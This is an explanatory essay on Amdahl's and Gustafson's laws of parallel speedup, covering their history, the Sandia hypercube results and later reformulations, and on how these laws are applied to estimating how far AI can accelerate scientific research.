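# Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law as analogies for AI-accelerated science

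## What Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law say about computers

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are two formulas from parallel computing, the practice of putting many processors to work on one problem. Each gives the gain from extra processors when some steps of the work have to run one after another. Amdahl's law goes back to a 1967 talk by Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, and it sets a limit on the gain. John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories published his law in 1988. It sets no limit, because it assumes that users take on bigger problems when they get bigger machines. Both laws now turn up in arguments about how much artificial intelligence can speed up science, but they are easiest to understand as claims about computers.

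### One job, many processors

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on a single processor. Ninety of those hours are spent on calculations that don't depend on one another, so any number of processors can share them. The other ten are spent on steps that must run in order because each needs the result of the one before. The serial fraction, written f, is the share of the running time that extra processors cannot shorten. Here f is 0.1.

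Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so it measures latency, the time one job takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of jobs finished per unit of time, and improving one can worsen the other. Suppose the owner of this job has 100 processors. If all of them work on it together, the ten serial hours stay the same, the ninety parallel hours shrink to 0.9, and the job finishes in 10.9 hours. Running a hundred such jobs this way, one after another, would take 1,090 hours. If each processor instead gets its own job, all hundred finish in 100 hours. That is about eleven times the throughput, although each job takes about nine times as long.

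Amdahl's law concerns the single job. Call the time on one processor 1, and let N be the number of processors:

Time on one processor = f + (1 − f) = 1

Time on N processors = f + (1 − f)/N

Speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

For the 100-hour job the formula gives:

| Processors (N) | Serial hours | Parallel hours | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 5.3 |
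| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 | 10.09 | 9.9 |

Going from 100 processors to 1,000 saves about 49 minutes. As N grows, the parallel term approaches zero and the speedup approaches its limit of 1/f, which is 10 in this case. Reducing the serial part now helps more than adding processors. With 100 processors, cutting the serial part from ten hours to five shortens the job to 5.9 hours, a speedup of 17. Doubling the processors instead shortens it to 10.45 hours, a speedup of 9.6.

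### What Amdahl argued in 1967

At a computing conference in Atlantic City, Amdahl debated Daniel Slotnick, the designer of ILLIAC IV, a machine whose many processors would all carry out the same instruction at once on different data. *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, the published version of Amdahl's talk, rests mainly on one measurement. Computers spent about 40% of their executed instructions on what he called data management housekeeping, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. The work looked sequential to him. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve it, but that anyone was unlikely to cut it to a third.

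From this he put the limit at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. He did not show the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct. Half of 40% is 20%, and 1/0.2 is 5. A third of 40% is a little over 13%, which would allow 7.5, and he regarded that as out of reach. (The word he used for the limited quantity was "throughput", loosely, for the rate at which a machine gets through a program. He was talking about one program at a time.)

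Amdahl thought a separate processor for the housekeeping would not help much either. If housekeeping is a fifth to a quarter of the instructions, the processor doing the rest of the work can be only three or four times as fast as the housekeeping one before it finishes early and has to wait. He concluded that effort spent on high parallel rates is wasted unless sequential rates improve by nearly as much.

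The first of the paper's two less-quoted arguments is that real physical problems are untidy. Boundaries are irregular, materials vary from place to place, and some calculations converge only if the program sweeps through the grid in a certain order. Amdahl estimated that this untidiness reduces a parallel machine's performance by a factor of about 3 to 10, compared with a cleaned-up version of the problem. He took the likely case to be 25% housekeeping, with another 10% of the problem's own operations forced into sequence. With those shares, the formula gives a speedup of less than three for a machine with 32 arithmetic units.

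Amdahl's other argument was about cost. Surveys of the time suggested that a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so doubling the hardware in a single machine should quadruple its performance. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware and deliver about 1.8 times the performance. He admitted that the hard part was knowing how to use the extra hardware in a single machine, and he could only point to past success and quote the Rev. Adam Clayton Powell: "Keep the faith, baby!" Single processors kept getting faster for a few decades, until the big chip makers ran out of easy ways to speed them up in the mid-2000s and began putting several on each chip.

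Amdahl (1967) contains no formula, as the editors of an engineering society's newsletter noted when they reprinted it forty years later. The formula seems to have been in Amdahl's talk, though. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), which a colleague wrote after his death, his slides included the standard engineering formula for a fixed-size process that runs at two speeds. He estimated that the operating system of a machine like ILLIAC IV would use 25 to 45 percent of the processor cycles, and concluded that 64 processors would give a speedup of two to four. (The formula gives 3.8 for 25 percent and 2.2 for 45 percent.) Three years after the talk, Willis Ware wrote out the algebra of the argument in a report for RAND, an American research institute, and called it "Amdahl's law".

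The colleague was not at the debate and wrote nearly half a century after it, so this alone would be weak evidence. But Amdahl (2013), in an account of his career for the magazine *Computer*, also set out to clarify the formula as he had presented it at the conference. So the common story that others invented the formula and attributed it to him seems to be wrong. He apparently presented it at the conference but left it out of the printed paper.

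According to the colleague, Amdahl said he had never meant the argument to cover machines in which each processor has its own memory and follows its own instructions. The machine at Sandia was of exactly this kind.

### Gustafson's reply from Sandia

In the mid-1980s many computer scientists doubted that a machine with a thousand processors could be worth building, usually because of Amdahl's law. In 1985 Alan Karp challenged the field to show a speedup of at least 200 on a real scientific program, and offered $100 of his own money. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report, Karp did not think 200 was an unbreakable limit and wanted to prod people into trying. Gordon Bell, then a senior official at the US National Science Foundation, added prizes of $1,000.

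A team at Sandia won both the Karp Prize and the Gordon Bell Award using an NCUBE/ten, a machine with 1,024 processors. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speedups on it of 1,021 for the stresses in a loaded beam, 1,020 for a surface wave hitting barriers and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow. He put the serial fractions of these applications at 0.4 to 0.8 percent. For those fractions and 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula gives speedups between about 110 and 200.

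Gustafson explained the gap by what users do with a faster machine. Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same and takes less time, but Gustafson argued that hardly anyone works that way outside academic research. Someone who simulates a fluid and gets a faster computer will use a finer grid, more time steps or a more elaborate method, until the run again takes as long as they are willing to wait. It is therefore better to hold the running time fixed. The extra work is almost entirely parallel, because loading the program, starting up and reading input take about as long for a large problem as for a small one.

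The formula that follows from this was not his own: he credited it to Edwin Barsis, a colleague at Sandia. It starts from the parallel machine and works backwards. Let a run on N processors take one unit of time, with f of it serial and the rest parallel. One processor working alone would need the same f for the serial part, and N times as long for the part that N processors had shared:

Time on N processors = f + (1 − f) = 1

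Time on one processor = f + (1 − f)N

Scaled speedup = f + (1 − f)N

The owner of the 100-hour job might keep its running time at 100 hours no matter how many processors are added, with ten of those hours spent on serial work and ninety on parallel work.

| Processors (N) | Parallel work done in 90 hours (processor-hours) | Hours one processor would need | Scaled speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 190 | 1.9 |
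| 10 | 900 | 910 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 9,010 | 90.1 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 90,010 | 900.1 |

The speedup does not level off, because each added processor raises it by 0.9 for as long as the owner has uses for a bigger job. In the second table, the owner still waits 100 hours but gets a larger answer.

Programmers call finishing the same job faster strong scaling, and doing a bigger job in the same time weak scaling. Wolfe (2015), in *Compilers and More*, illustrates weak scaling with a weather service that has two to four hours to compute the daily forecast. When it buys a faster computer, it uses those hours to compute a more precise forecast, because nobody needs the old one sooner. Wolfe adds that some users have problems that do not grow, and only strong scaling matters to them. Gustafson's claim that the size of the parallel work is "virtually never" independent of the number of processors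 was too strong.

### What the Sandia runs measured

The note is two pages long. The full account, by Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, is more informative, and it complicates the contrast between 1,020 and 200. The team ran each program both ways:

| Program | Speedup at fixed size | Scaled speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wave | 637 | 1,020 |
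| Fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 |
| Loaded beam | 502 | 1,019 |

(The scaled figures for the beam and the fluid differ slightly from those in the note.) With the job held fixed, as Amdahl's law requires, the machine reached more than double Karp's target of 200. The figures of 110 to 200 were calculated by putting the wrong serial fraction into the formula. The 0.4 to 0.8 percent in the note are shares of the running time on 1,024 processors, whereas Amdahl's f is a share of the running time on one. Measured that way, the three programs had serial fractions of only 0.06 to 0.1 percent. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, a later paper, also criticizes the note on this point, saying that the two percentages look alike and people confuse them.

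At fixed size, the wave program followed a wave over a grid of 192 by 192 points. One processor needed 12,780 seconds, about three and a half hours. All 1,024 processors together took 20.0 seconds, against an ideal of 12.5. Gustafson and colleagues accounted for the extra 7.5 seconds. Each processor had a patch of only 6 by 6 points, and working through such short rows added 4.2 seconds. Passing messages between neighbours added another 2.6, and loading and output 0.7. Only loading and output closely resemble Amdahl's housekeeping. The other delays come from dividing a small job among so many processors, and they matter less when the patches are bigger.

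In the scaled run, every processor had a full 192-by-192 patch, which made a grid of 6,144 by 6,144 points. The run took 12,824 seconds, nearly the same as the small grid on one processor. The speedup of 1,020 is inferred, because the big grid needs 340 megabytes, more than any single processor could hold. The team measured how much of each processor's time went on work that a lone processor would not have had to do, and added up the efficiencies. They estimated that one processor with enough memory would have taken about five months. The inference looks safe because they timed the overheads directly.

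It is less clear that the users' waiting time stayed fixed, which was the point of the argument. The team held constant the amount of the problem on each processor. In the wave program, a finer grid needs proportionately shorter time steps, so the same number of steps on a grid 32 times finer covers only 1/32 of the physical time. An engineer who wanted the finer picture of the same event would wait 32 times as long, nearly five days. To stay within three and a half hours, the engineer could refine the grid only about tenfold in each direction. The wait grew more plainly in the beam program, where a finer beam takes more rounds of calculation to settle. The small version took four and a half hours on one processor, while the largest needed more than a week on the full machine, and the team timed only part of that run. The speedup ratios still hold, since one processor would have been slowed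 by the same factor, but the extra computing power added less detail than the number of processors suggests.

### What both formulas take for granted

Gustafson's formula assumes that the serial part stays the same size as the job grows. Wolfe calls this the important assumption and says it holds often enough to make large parallel machines useful. If the serial part grows with the problem, the second table above is wrong, and its ten serial hours become twenty or a hundred.

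The serial fraction can also move the other way, since it depends partly on how the program is written. Loading a program onto the Sandia machine looks like a serial step, because one host computer has to send a copy to every processor. When the host sent every copy itself, loading took 61 seconds for 512 processors. Gustafson and colleagues cut this to 1.33 seconds by having each processor that received a copy pass it on, so that the number of copies doubled each round. They handled sums and maxima over all the processors in much the same way. Wolfe thinks Amdahl's 40% was far too pessimistic because programmers have since learned to write highly parallel code.

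Search is a stranger exception. Wolfe imagines two people looking for a number in a telephone book, one starting at the front and the other in the middle. On average they take half as long as one person. But if the number is the first entry in the second half, the second person finds it at once, and the speedup is far more than the factor of two expected from two searchers. Neither formula allows for this, because in both the amount of work is set before the processors start.

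## Why the two laws do not contradict each other

For any one job on any one machine, Amdahl's formula and Gustafson's formula give the same speedup. They appear to disagree because people use different measurements of the serial fraction in them. Yuan Shi's 1996 paper *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* concluded that there is only one law, written in two ways. His algebra is correct, but it does not resolve Amdahl and Gustafson's disagreement about which job matters.

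### One ratio, written two ways

Suppose the serial part of a job takes s hours, and the parallel part would take p hours on one processor. Then, on N processors,

Speedup = (s + p) / (s + p/N)

The speedup is (s + p)/(s + p/N). Dividing the top and bottom by s + p, the time on one processor, gives Amdahl's formula, and dividing them by s + p/N, the time on N processors, gives Gustafson's. The serial fraction is therefore s as a share of the one-processor time in Amdahl's formula and s as a share of the N-processor time in Gustafson's.

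Shi's example is a program that runs for ten seconds on ten processors and spends six of those seconds on serial work. The serial fraction of that time is 0.6, so Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. Amdahl's formula uses the serial fraction of the time on a single processor. One processor would need 46 seconds, six for the serial part and forty for the rest, so that fraction is 6/46, or about 0.13, and Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. Using 0.6 in Amdahl's formula instead gives only 1.6.

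The same conversion works for the 100-hour job from the previous section, run on 100 processors. For the enlarged version, Gustafson's formula with f = 0.1 gave a speedup of 90.1. One processor would need 9,010 hours for that version, and the ten serial hours are 0.111 percent of that time. Amdahl's formula with 0.111 percent also gives 90.1. In the other direction, the original job takes 10.9 hours on 100 processors, and ten of those hours, or 91.7 percent, are serial. Gustafson's formula with 91.7 percent gives 9.2, the same speedup Amdahl's formula gives for the original job.

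| Job | Serial share of time on 1 processor | Serial share of time on 100 processors | Speedup from either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 92% | 9.2 |
| Enlarged | 0.11% | 10% | 90.1 |

Shi converted the serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent in Gustafson's note into the form Amdahl's formula uses and got 0.0004 to 0.0008 percent. With these values, the formula reproduced the Sandia speedups of 1,016 to 1,020. The converted fractions are for the enlarged runs. At fixed size, the same programs had serial fractions of 0.06 to 0.1 percent, more than a hundred times larger. So a program's serial fraction depends on the size of the problem and can change greatly as the problem grows.

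Shi also thought that Gustafson's formula gives an illusion of endless growth. The speedup rises in a straight line only while f stays the same, but for any given job the formula's f rises with N. For the original 100-hour job, it is 53 percent on ten processors, 92 percent on 100 and 99 percent on 1,000. It stays at 10 percent only if the owner enlarges the job every time the machine grows, so each point on the line represents a different job. Shi advised comparing running times instead of using serial percentages.

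The equivalence holds only if both machines do the same total amount of calculation. Shi's counterexample is a crude sorting method in which the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. If the method compares every pair once, a list of 1,000 items takes about 500,000 comparisons. Splitting it into ten lists of 100, sorting each and merging them takes fewer than 60,000. Ten processors working this way would be about 36 times as fast as one processor sorting the whole list. Most of that gain comes from splitting the list, which a single processor could also do. Shi proposes comparing the parallel program with the best serial one, which reduces the speedup to about four.

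### How far the job grows

Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, considered what happens when something other than the time available stops a job from growing. On many parallel machines each processor comes with its own memory, and a problem that does not fit into the combined memory runs very slowly or not at all. Let G be the factor by which the parallel work grows when N processors, with N times the memory, replace one. As before, f is the serial share of the original job on one processor. The formula is:

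Memory-bounded speedup = (f + (1 − f)G) / (f + (1 − f)G/N)

The numerator is the time one processor would need for the enlarged job, and the denominator is the time N processors need, both as multiples of the original running time. If the job does not grow, G is 1, the numerator is 1, and the fraction becomes Amdahl's formula. If the parallel work grows in step with the number of processors, G is N, the denominator is 1, and the fraction becomes Gustafson's formula.

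Sun and Ni worked through an intermediate case, the multiplication of two square matrices (grids of numbers). One processor's memory has to hold three grids of equal size: the two inputs and the answer. To avoid sending data between processors, the programmer can give each one a full copy of the first grid and a slice of the other two. With many processors the slices become very thin, so the copied grid can grow to fill almost all of the memory that used to hold three grids. It can have at most three times as many entries, or about 1.7 times as many rows. The work grows with the cube of the number of rows, so G cannot exceed about 5.2 however many processors there are. The exact expression for N processors is G = (3N/(N + 2))^1.5, which gives 5.04 for 100 processors.

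If the serial fraction of the original job is 0.1, the formula then gives a speedup of 31.9. With unlimited processors, the speedup would still level off at about 48, nearly five times Amdahl's limit of 10 for the same serial fraction.

The other extreme is to copy nothing and have the processors pass pieces of the grids around. If passing them costs no time, then the whole memory is free for a bigger problem and G is N^1.5, or 1,000 for 100 processors. Applied to the 100-hour job, the four cases look like this:

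| How the job grows | G | Hours on 100 processors | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (Amdahl) | 1 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Matrices, with copies | 5.04 | 14.5 | 31.9 |
| To fill the same time (Gustafson) | 100 | 100 | 90.1 |
| Matrices, without copies | 1,000 | 910 | 98.9 |

The highest speedup comes with the longest wait. An owner who fills all the memory without making copies waits 38 days for the answer instead of four. Sun and Ni say that time is likely to be the limit when G is larger than N, and memory when G is smaller. In research, the limiting resource could be laboratory capacity.

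The formula still assumes that the serial part stays the same size. This mattered about twenty years after Gustafson's note, when the argument over Amdahl's law resumed, this time about how many processor cores to put on one chip. Sun, Chen and Byna, in *Scalable Computing in the Multicore Era*, complained that established chip makers were citing the law as a reason to stay with a few cores. In their model, the serial part is the time spent fetching data from memory, which extra cores cannot shorten. In one case, where computation makes up 80 percent of the instructions, the speedup for a fixed workload stops at about five. If the workload grows with the number of cores, the speedup rises linearly. But they get this result by assuming that fetching data takes no longer for a bigger problem, which is doubtful because bigger problems usually have more data to fetch. They acknowledge that data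 access remains a hurdle.

### What the extra work is worth

The speedup of 90.1 for the enlarged job is relative to a single processor, which would take just over a year to finish it. If the owner would never have waited that long for the answer, it is odd to say that the machine has made the owner 90 times better off.

Economists have long faced a version of this problem in measuring living standards. When some prices fall and people buy different things, the measured improvement depends on whether economists value the purchases at the old prices or the new ones. The same calculation works with hours in place of prices. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not published results.

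Suppose a researcher spends 10 of every 100 hours on work that a new tool does not help with and 90 on work that it makes 100 times faster, and keeps to this split after getting the tool. Let a unit of work be what took an hour before. In 100 hours, the researcher used to do 10 units of the unaided work and 90 of the work that the tool speeds up, and now does 10 and 9,000.

At the new speeds, a unit of accelerated work takes a hundredth of an hour. The old bundle would take 10.9 hours and the new one takes 100, so the new bundle is 9.2 times as large, which is Amdahl's figure. At the old speeds, the old bundle took 100 hours and the new one would have taken 9,010, so the new bundle is 90.1 times as large, which is Gustafson's figure. The value of the work might instead follow what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, in which the amount of unaided work raised to the power 0.1 is multiplied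 by the amount of accelerated work raised to the power 0.9. The unaided work has not grown and the accelerated work has grown a hundredfold, so the gain is 1^0.1 × 100^0.9, or about 63.

| How to value the work | Old bundle | New bundle | Gain | Average of the speeds 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At new time costs | 10.9 | 100 | 9.2 | Harmonic: 1/(0.1/1 + 0.9/100) |
| Multiplied together | 72.2 | 4,560 | 63.1 | Geometric: 1^0.1 × 100^0.9 |
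| At old time costs | 100 | 9,010 | 90.1 | Arithmetic: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100 |

All three gains are means of the same two speeds, weighted 0.1 and 0.9. The harmonic mean is the lowest and the arithmetic mean the highest, unless the speeds are equal. In *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, Nematallah (2026) derives Amdahl's law as a harmonic mean that weights each section of a program by its share of the original running time. He recommends this mean when the sections run one after another and the total time matters. For independent test programs, whose lengths don't indicate their importance, he recommends the geometric mean.

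METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, applied the economists' version to AI at work. In its example, a software engineer values their output by multiplying the number of documents by the number of code changes and taking the square root. AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, while a document still takes one hour. The gain is 67 percent measured by time saved on the old mix of tasks, 124 percent by value, and 200 percent by time saved on the new mix. METR does not describe these as averages, but 1.67, 2.24 and 3 are the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of 1 and 5, the speedups for documents and code changes.

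METR claims that, in general, the gain in value lies between the other two. With the tool, the researcher could still do 9.2 times as much of the old mix of work in 100 hours, so the mix they actually choose must be worth at least that much. Without the tool, they could have done 1/90.1 of the new mix in 100 hours but preferred the old mix, so the new mix is worth at most 90.1 times the old one.

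Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give the proof in *Formal Uplift* and credit it to A. A. Konüs's price-index theory. The proof assumes that doubling all the work doubles its value and that people divide their time in the best way. METR warns that the order could reverse if people misjudge how much AI helps them.

The range from 9.2 to 90.1 is very wide, and the position within it depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. It is zero when people need the two kinds in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it grows as they become more interchangeable. If ε is constant, and f is the share of time that the unaided work took before the tool, the gain is

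Gain = (f + (1 − f)N^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) uses this formula for a tool that makes a tenth of someone's work five times faster. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for the researcher.

| Elasticity (ε) | Gain from 5× on 10% of time | Gain from 100× on 90% of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.09 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 27.7 |
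| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.18 | 63.1 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 90.1 |
| Unlimited (interchangeable) | 5 | 100 |

Cunningham labels the case where the two kinds of work are used in fixed proportions "Amdahl". At an elasticity of substitution of two, the formula becomes f + (1 − f)N, which is Gustafson's. The researcher keeps the 10/90 split of time only when the elasticity is one. At higher elasticities, time shifts to the accelerated work, which takes up 99.9 percent of the hours at an elasticity of two.

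It therefore matters whether someone measures the split before or after the tool arrives. In Cunningham's second table, the tenth is the share of time that the accelerated work takes with the tool, and the order of the gains is reversed. Fixed proportions now give a gain of 40 percent, and an elasticity of two gives 8.7 percent. The 40 percent figure is another case of Shi's equivalence, because a share of the time on the faster machine belongs in Gustafson's formula. A claim that AI speeds up half of someone's work fivefold could mean an overall speedup of 1.67 times or 3 times, even with fixed proportions, depending on whether "half" is the share of their time before AI or after it.

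Strictly fixed proportions are probably rare. Kwa (2026) points out that if researchers spent half their time coding and needed code in fixed proportion to everything else, their code output could at most double. But the AI company Anthropic reports an eightfold rise.

Gustafson's figure can be far too high when the extra work has little value. Cunningham imagines a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. People who used to spend almost nothing on gold save almost nothing. If they then spend 1 percent of their income on gold goods, which would have cost their entire income at the old price, the technology seems to have doubled their wealth. But most of the gold only replaces steel and bronze. He suspects that chatbots often work like this. Someone who uses a chatbot to do literature reviews in five minutes a day that would otherwise take eight hours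 seems to do sixteen hours' work in an eight-hour day, but they would not have spent eight hours on those reviews without it.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham and Whitfill show that, for such work, the time saved on the new mix of tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

Survey answers show a gap between speed and value in the direction that the theory predicts. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they did their tasks three times as fast, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The sizes of these effects are unreliable because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and because people in a METR experiment in early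 2025 overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

Amdahl's figure is right for someone who wants only the original job done, while Gustafson's is right for someone who would gladly have done the bigger job even at the old speed. Both figures use the same f and N, so two people who agree on those values can still differ tenfold about the gain. To settle the difference, they would have to find out whether the job grows and agree on what the extra work is worth, and a formula can't determine either.

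## What stands for the serial part in research

An engineer can time a program to find its serial part. Nobody can time a research project so neatly, so people who apply Amdahl's law to science have to decide what counts as the serial part and then estimate its size. Most of them reason in the same way, from four premises to a conclusion:

1. A research project consists of stages that follow one another.
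2. AI makes some stages much faster and does not shorten the others.
3. People know what share of the project's time each stage takes, and the stages that AI does not shorten take as long with AI as they did without it.
4. The aim is to finish a given piece of research sooner.
5. Therefore the project can finish at most 1/f times sooner, where f is the share of its time that AI does not shorten.

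The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who expects a bigger gain has to reject at least one of them. Interviews with researchers show how far their work falls into successive stages. Fields where AI has already taken over one stage, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, show whether the other stages kept their old pace. The share of time each stage takes changes if better predictions let a lab run fewer experiments, or if researchers change their methods once analysis takes almost no time. The argument also assumes that a lab wants to finish one project early, but a lab may prefer to run ten projects.

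### Two estimates of the limit

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the argument to biomedical research. He accepts that AI can search the literature, propose hypotheses and analyse data quickly, but he thinks these tasks rarely limit how fast research moves. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most proposals need years of revision before anyone funds them. Ethics committees take months to approve work on people or animals. Mice with the right genes take many months to breed, and some must age before they are useful for studying a disease. He supposes that reading and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project's time, so doing both 100 times faster would shorten the project by slightly less than 5 percent.

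The 5 percent is only an example. It leaves out the data analysis and modelling that Blekhman lists among the tasks AI automates, so the true share is probably larger. But it would have to be much larger to support the forecasts he disputes, such as the one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10.

His best example is a San Francisco startup called Capable, which announced that it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup did not come from the AI. The example, which rests on the company's own announcement, also shows that f can change, because Capable shortened two of the delays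 on his list, approvals and animal work. Blekhman would agree, since he wants funders to decide within weeks and universities to speed up ethics review, and he expects large gains from AI once they do.

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, compares fields. He sorts the things that hold research back into deep thinking, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes regulation. AI mainly helps with the thinking and the routine labour. He guesses that AI can address perhaps 30 percent of what holds back commercial aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. For pure mathematics he guesses 90 percent. (In his formula, f stands for the share that AI *can* speed up, so his 0.3 for aviation is 0.7 in the notation used here.)

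| Case | Share that AI speeds up | Unaccelerated share (f) | Limit (1/f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and hypotheses in biomedicine (Blekhman) | 5% | 95% | 1.05 |
| Commercial aviation (Duraisamy) | 30% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Pure mathematics (Duraisamy) | 90% | 10% | 10 |

An error of five percentage points in the serial share would move the speedup limit only from 1.43 to 1.54 for aviation, but from 10 to 20 for mathematics. The estimated limit is therefore least reliable in the fields where AI could speed up research most.

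It is also unclear what Duraisamy's percentages measure. An obstacle can take up time, money or effort, but Amdahl's law needs shares of time. His account of aviation includes retraining pilots and replacing fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who regards the job as finished when regulators certify the new wing would leave those out and get a smaller f. Duraisamy calls his own analysis simplistic and says that the proportions could change once AI crosses some threshold. He is surely right that aviation is harder to speed up than mathematics, but the figure of 1.4 is no more reliable than the guessed percentages used to calculate it.

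### What researchers spend their time on

A better estimate would start from a list of what researchers do. For the research institute Epoch AI, Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers to describe their work. Their answers fell into six areas:

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a direction; planning particular experiments |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first working version; making it efficient at large scale; debugging |
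| Running experiments | Allocating computing time and submitting jobs; watching training runs for faults |
| Analysing results | Checking whether the results confirm the hypothesis; working out why the system behaved as it did |
| Communication | Mostly informal discussion within the project |
| Studying other work | Mostly reading the literature early in the project |

Most interviewees said that choosing and planning are extremely important, though these seem to take little time. All of them said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. People who work on small models barely mentioned running experiments, but it was a major job for some who train large ones, one of whom kept a spreadsheet by hand to organise it. So f varies a lot from project to project, even within one field.

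The areas do not follow one another in strict order either. A researcher writing a first version of an experiment may hit a bug, form a hypothesis about the cause and run a small experiment to check it before the main experiment has begun. Amdahl's arithmetic still works, since one can add up the time spent in each area over all visits. But each area's share of the total is hard to estimate in advance when nobody knows how many rounds a project will need, and researchers may choose to do more rounds if each one takes less time or effort.

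The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They acknowledge that real projects return to earlier stages. In drug discovery, the question might be how to act on a malfunctioning protein. The idea is a class of small molecules that might bind to it, the designs are particular molecules, and the test is a physical experiment. In mathematics, the question is an unproven conjecture, and the test is checking the proof.

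Testing can take years in some fields, while a computer can check a formal proof mechanically. A list of research stages is therefore not enough to identify the slow one.

### Three meanings of "serial"

In computing, "serial" can mean work that doesn't get faster, work that can't be split, or work that has to wait its turn. Using one word for all three does little harm there, because extra processors help only by sharing the work. In research the three are not always the same, because AI can make a single worker faster as well as add more workers, so work that can't be split may still get faster.

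| Example | Is it as slow with AI as without? | Is it impossible to split among many hands? | Must it wait for an earlier result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week cell culture | Yes | Usually | Only if that result decides what to grow |
| Telescope queue | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Ethics approval | Mostly | Partly | It waits for a study plan |
| Mathematical proof | No | Partly | Less than it seems |

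Cells that need two weeks to mature will take two weeks, no matter what software the lab uses or how many technicians it has. But if the lab only needs a certain number of cells, and the cells double every day, ten flasks will reach that number about three days before one flask does. The culture has to wait for an earlier result only if that result determines which cells to grow, and even then the lab can guess and start growing them right away.

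Astronomers queue for a telescope because other astronomers are using it. AI does not add clear nights to the year, but a second telescope would roughly halve the wait. More funding can therefore shorten this delay, although telescopes are expensive.

Ethics approval is a serial step mainly because researchers may not enrol any participants until they have it. AI can help write the application, but the committee still has to meet and discuss it. A university could clear a backlog by appointing more committees, but adding members to a committee won't shorten its discussion. Capable got its protocols approved before it needed them. The reviews may have taken as long as ever, but they no longer held up each new experiment.

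Mathematicians don't have to work through a proof in order, even though each line depends on earlier ones. One mathematician can prove a theorem by assuming a smaller result while a colleague is still trying to prove that result, though the first mathematician's effort is probably wasted if the result turns out to be false. Finding the right smaller results is harder to divide among people. AI can speed up all of this work, so a proof can have many steps that depend on one another and still have a small f.

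Arguments for a limit on the speedup usually depend only on the table's first question, whether AI leaves the step as slow as before. The other two questions are about what else might help. More money shortens the telescope queue, and starting early lets the approval finish before it is needed, but neither money nor an early start makes a mouse age faster.

### Working hours and calendar time

Researchers can say roughly how they spend their working hours, so it is tempting to estimate f from those. The answer can be badly wrong. Consider an invented project in which a team studies the effect of a drug on ageing mice:

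| Step | Calendar time | Working hours | Can start after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and approval | 2 months | 500 | – |
| Mouse study | 24 months | 1,500 | Planning and approval |
| Analysis of data from older studies | 20 months | 7,200 | Planning and approval |
| Final analysis | 2 months | 800 | Mouse study and older data |

The team spends 8,000 of its 10,000 hours, or 80 percent, on analysis. If AI makes all the analysis 100 times faster, the total falls to 2,080 hours, and Amdahl's formula applied to hours gives a speedup of 4.8. But the project's duration falls only from 28 months to 26, a speedup of 1.08, because the mice still take two years and the team was already doing most of its analysis while it waited for them.

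The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible duration of a project. Here it consists of planning, the mouse study and the final analysis. The analysis of older data is not on it and could run four months late without delaying the project. Amdahl's law can be used to estimate how soon the project ends only if f is a share of the time on the critical path. In this project f is 26 months out of 28, or 93 percent, although the same steps take only 20 percent of the hours.

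The critical path can also move. Suppose a new blood test shows the drug's effect after 12 months instead of 24. The project shrinks from 28 months to 24, not 16, because the team now has to wait for its 20 months of analysis. The blood test alone saves four months and the faster analysis alone saves two, but together they save 14, cutting the project to 14 months. Amdahl's formula does not account for this because it treats the steps as sequential.

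The same difficulty came up in Owen's interviews. He asked researchers what would change if an AI system could carry out well-defined experiments by itself. One said it would automate 60 percent of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Some of that gap must come from differences in their work, but another interviewee warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than one would expect from the share of hours.

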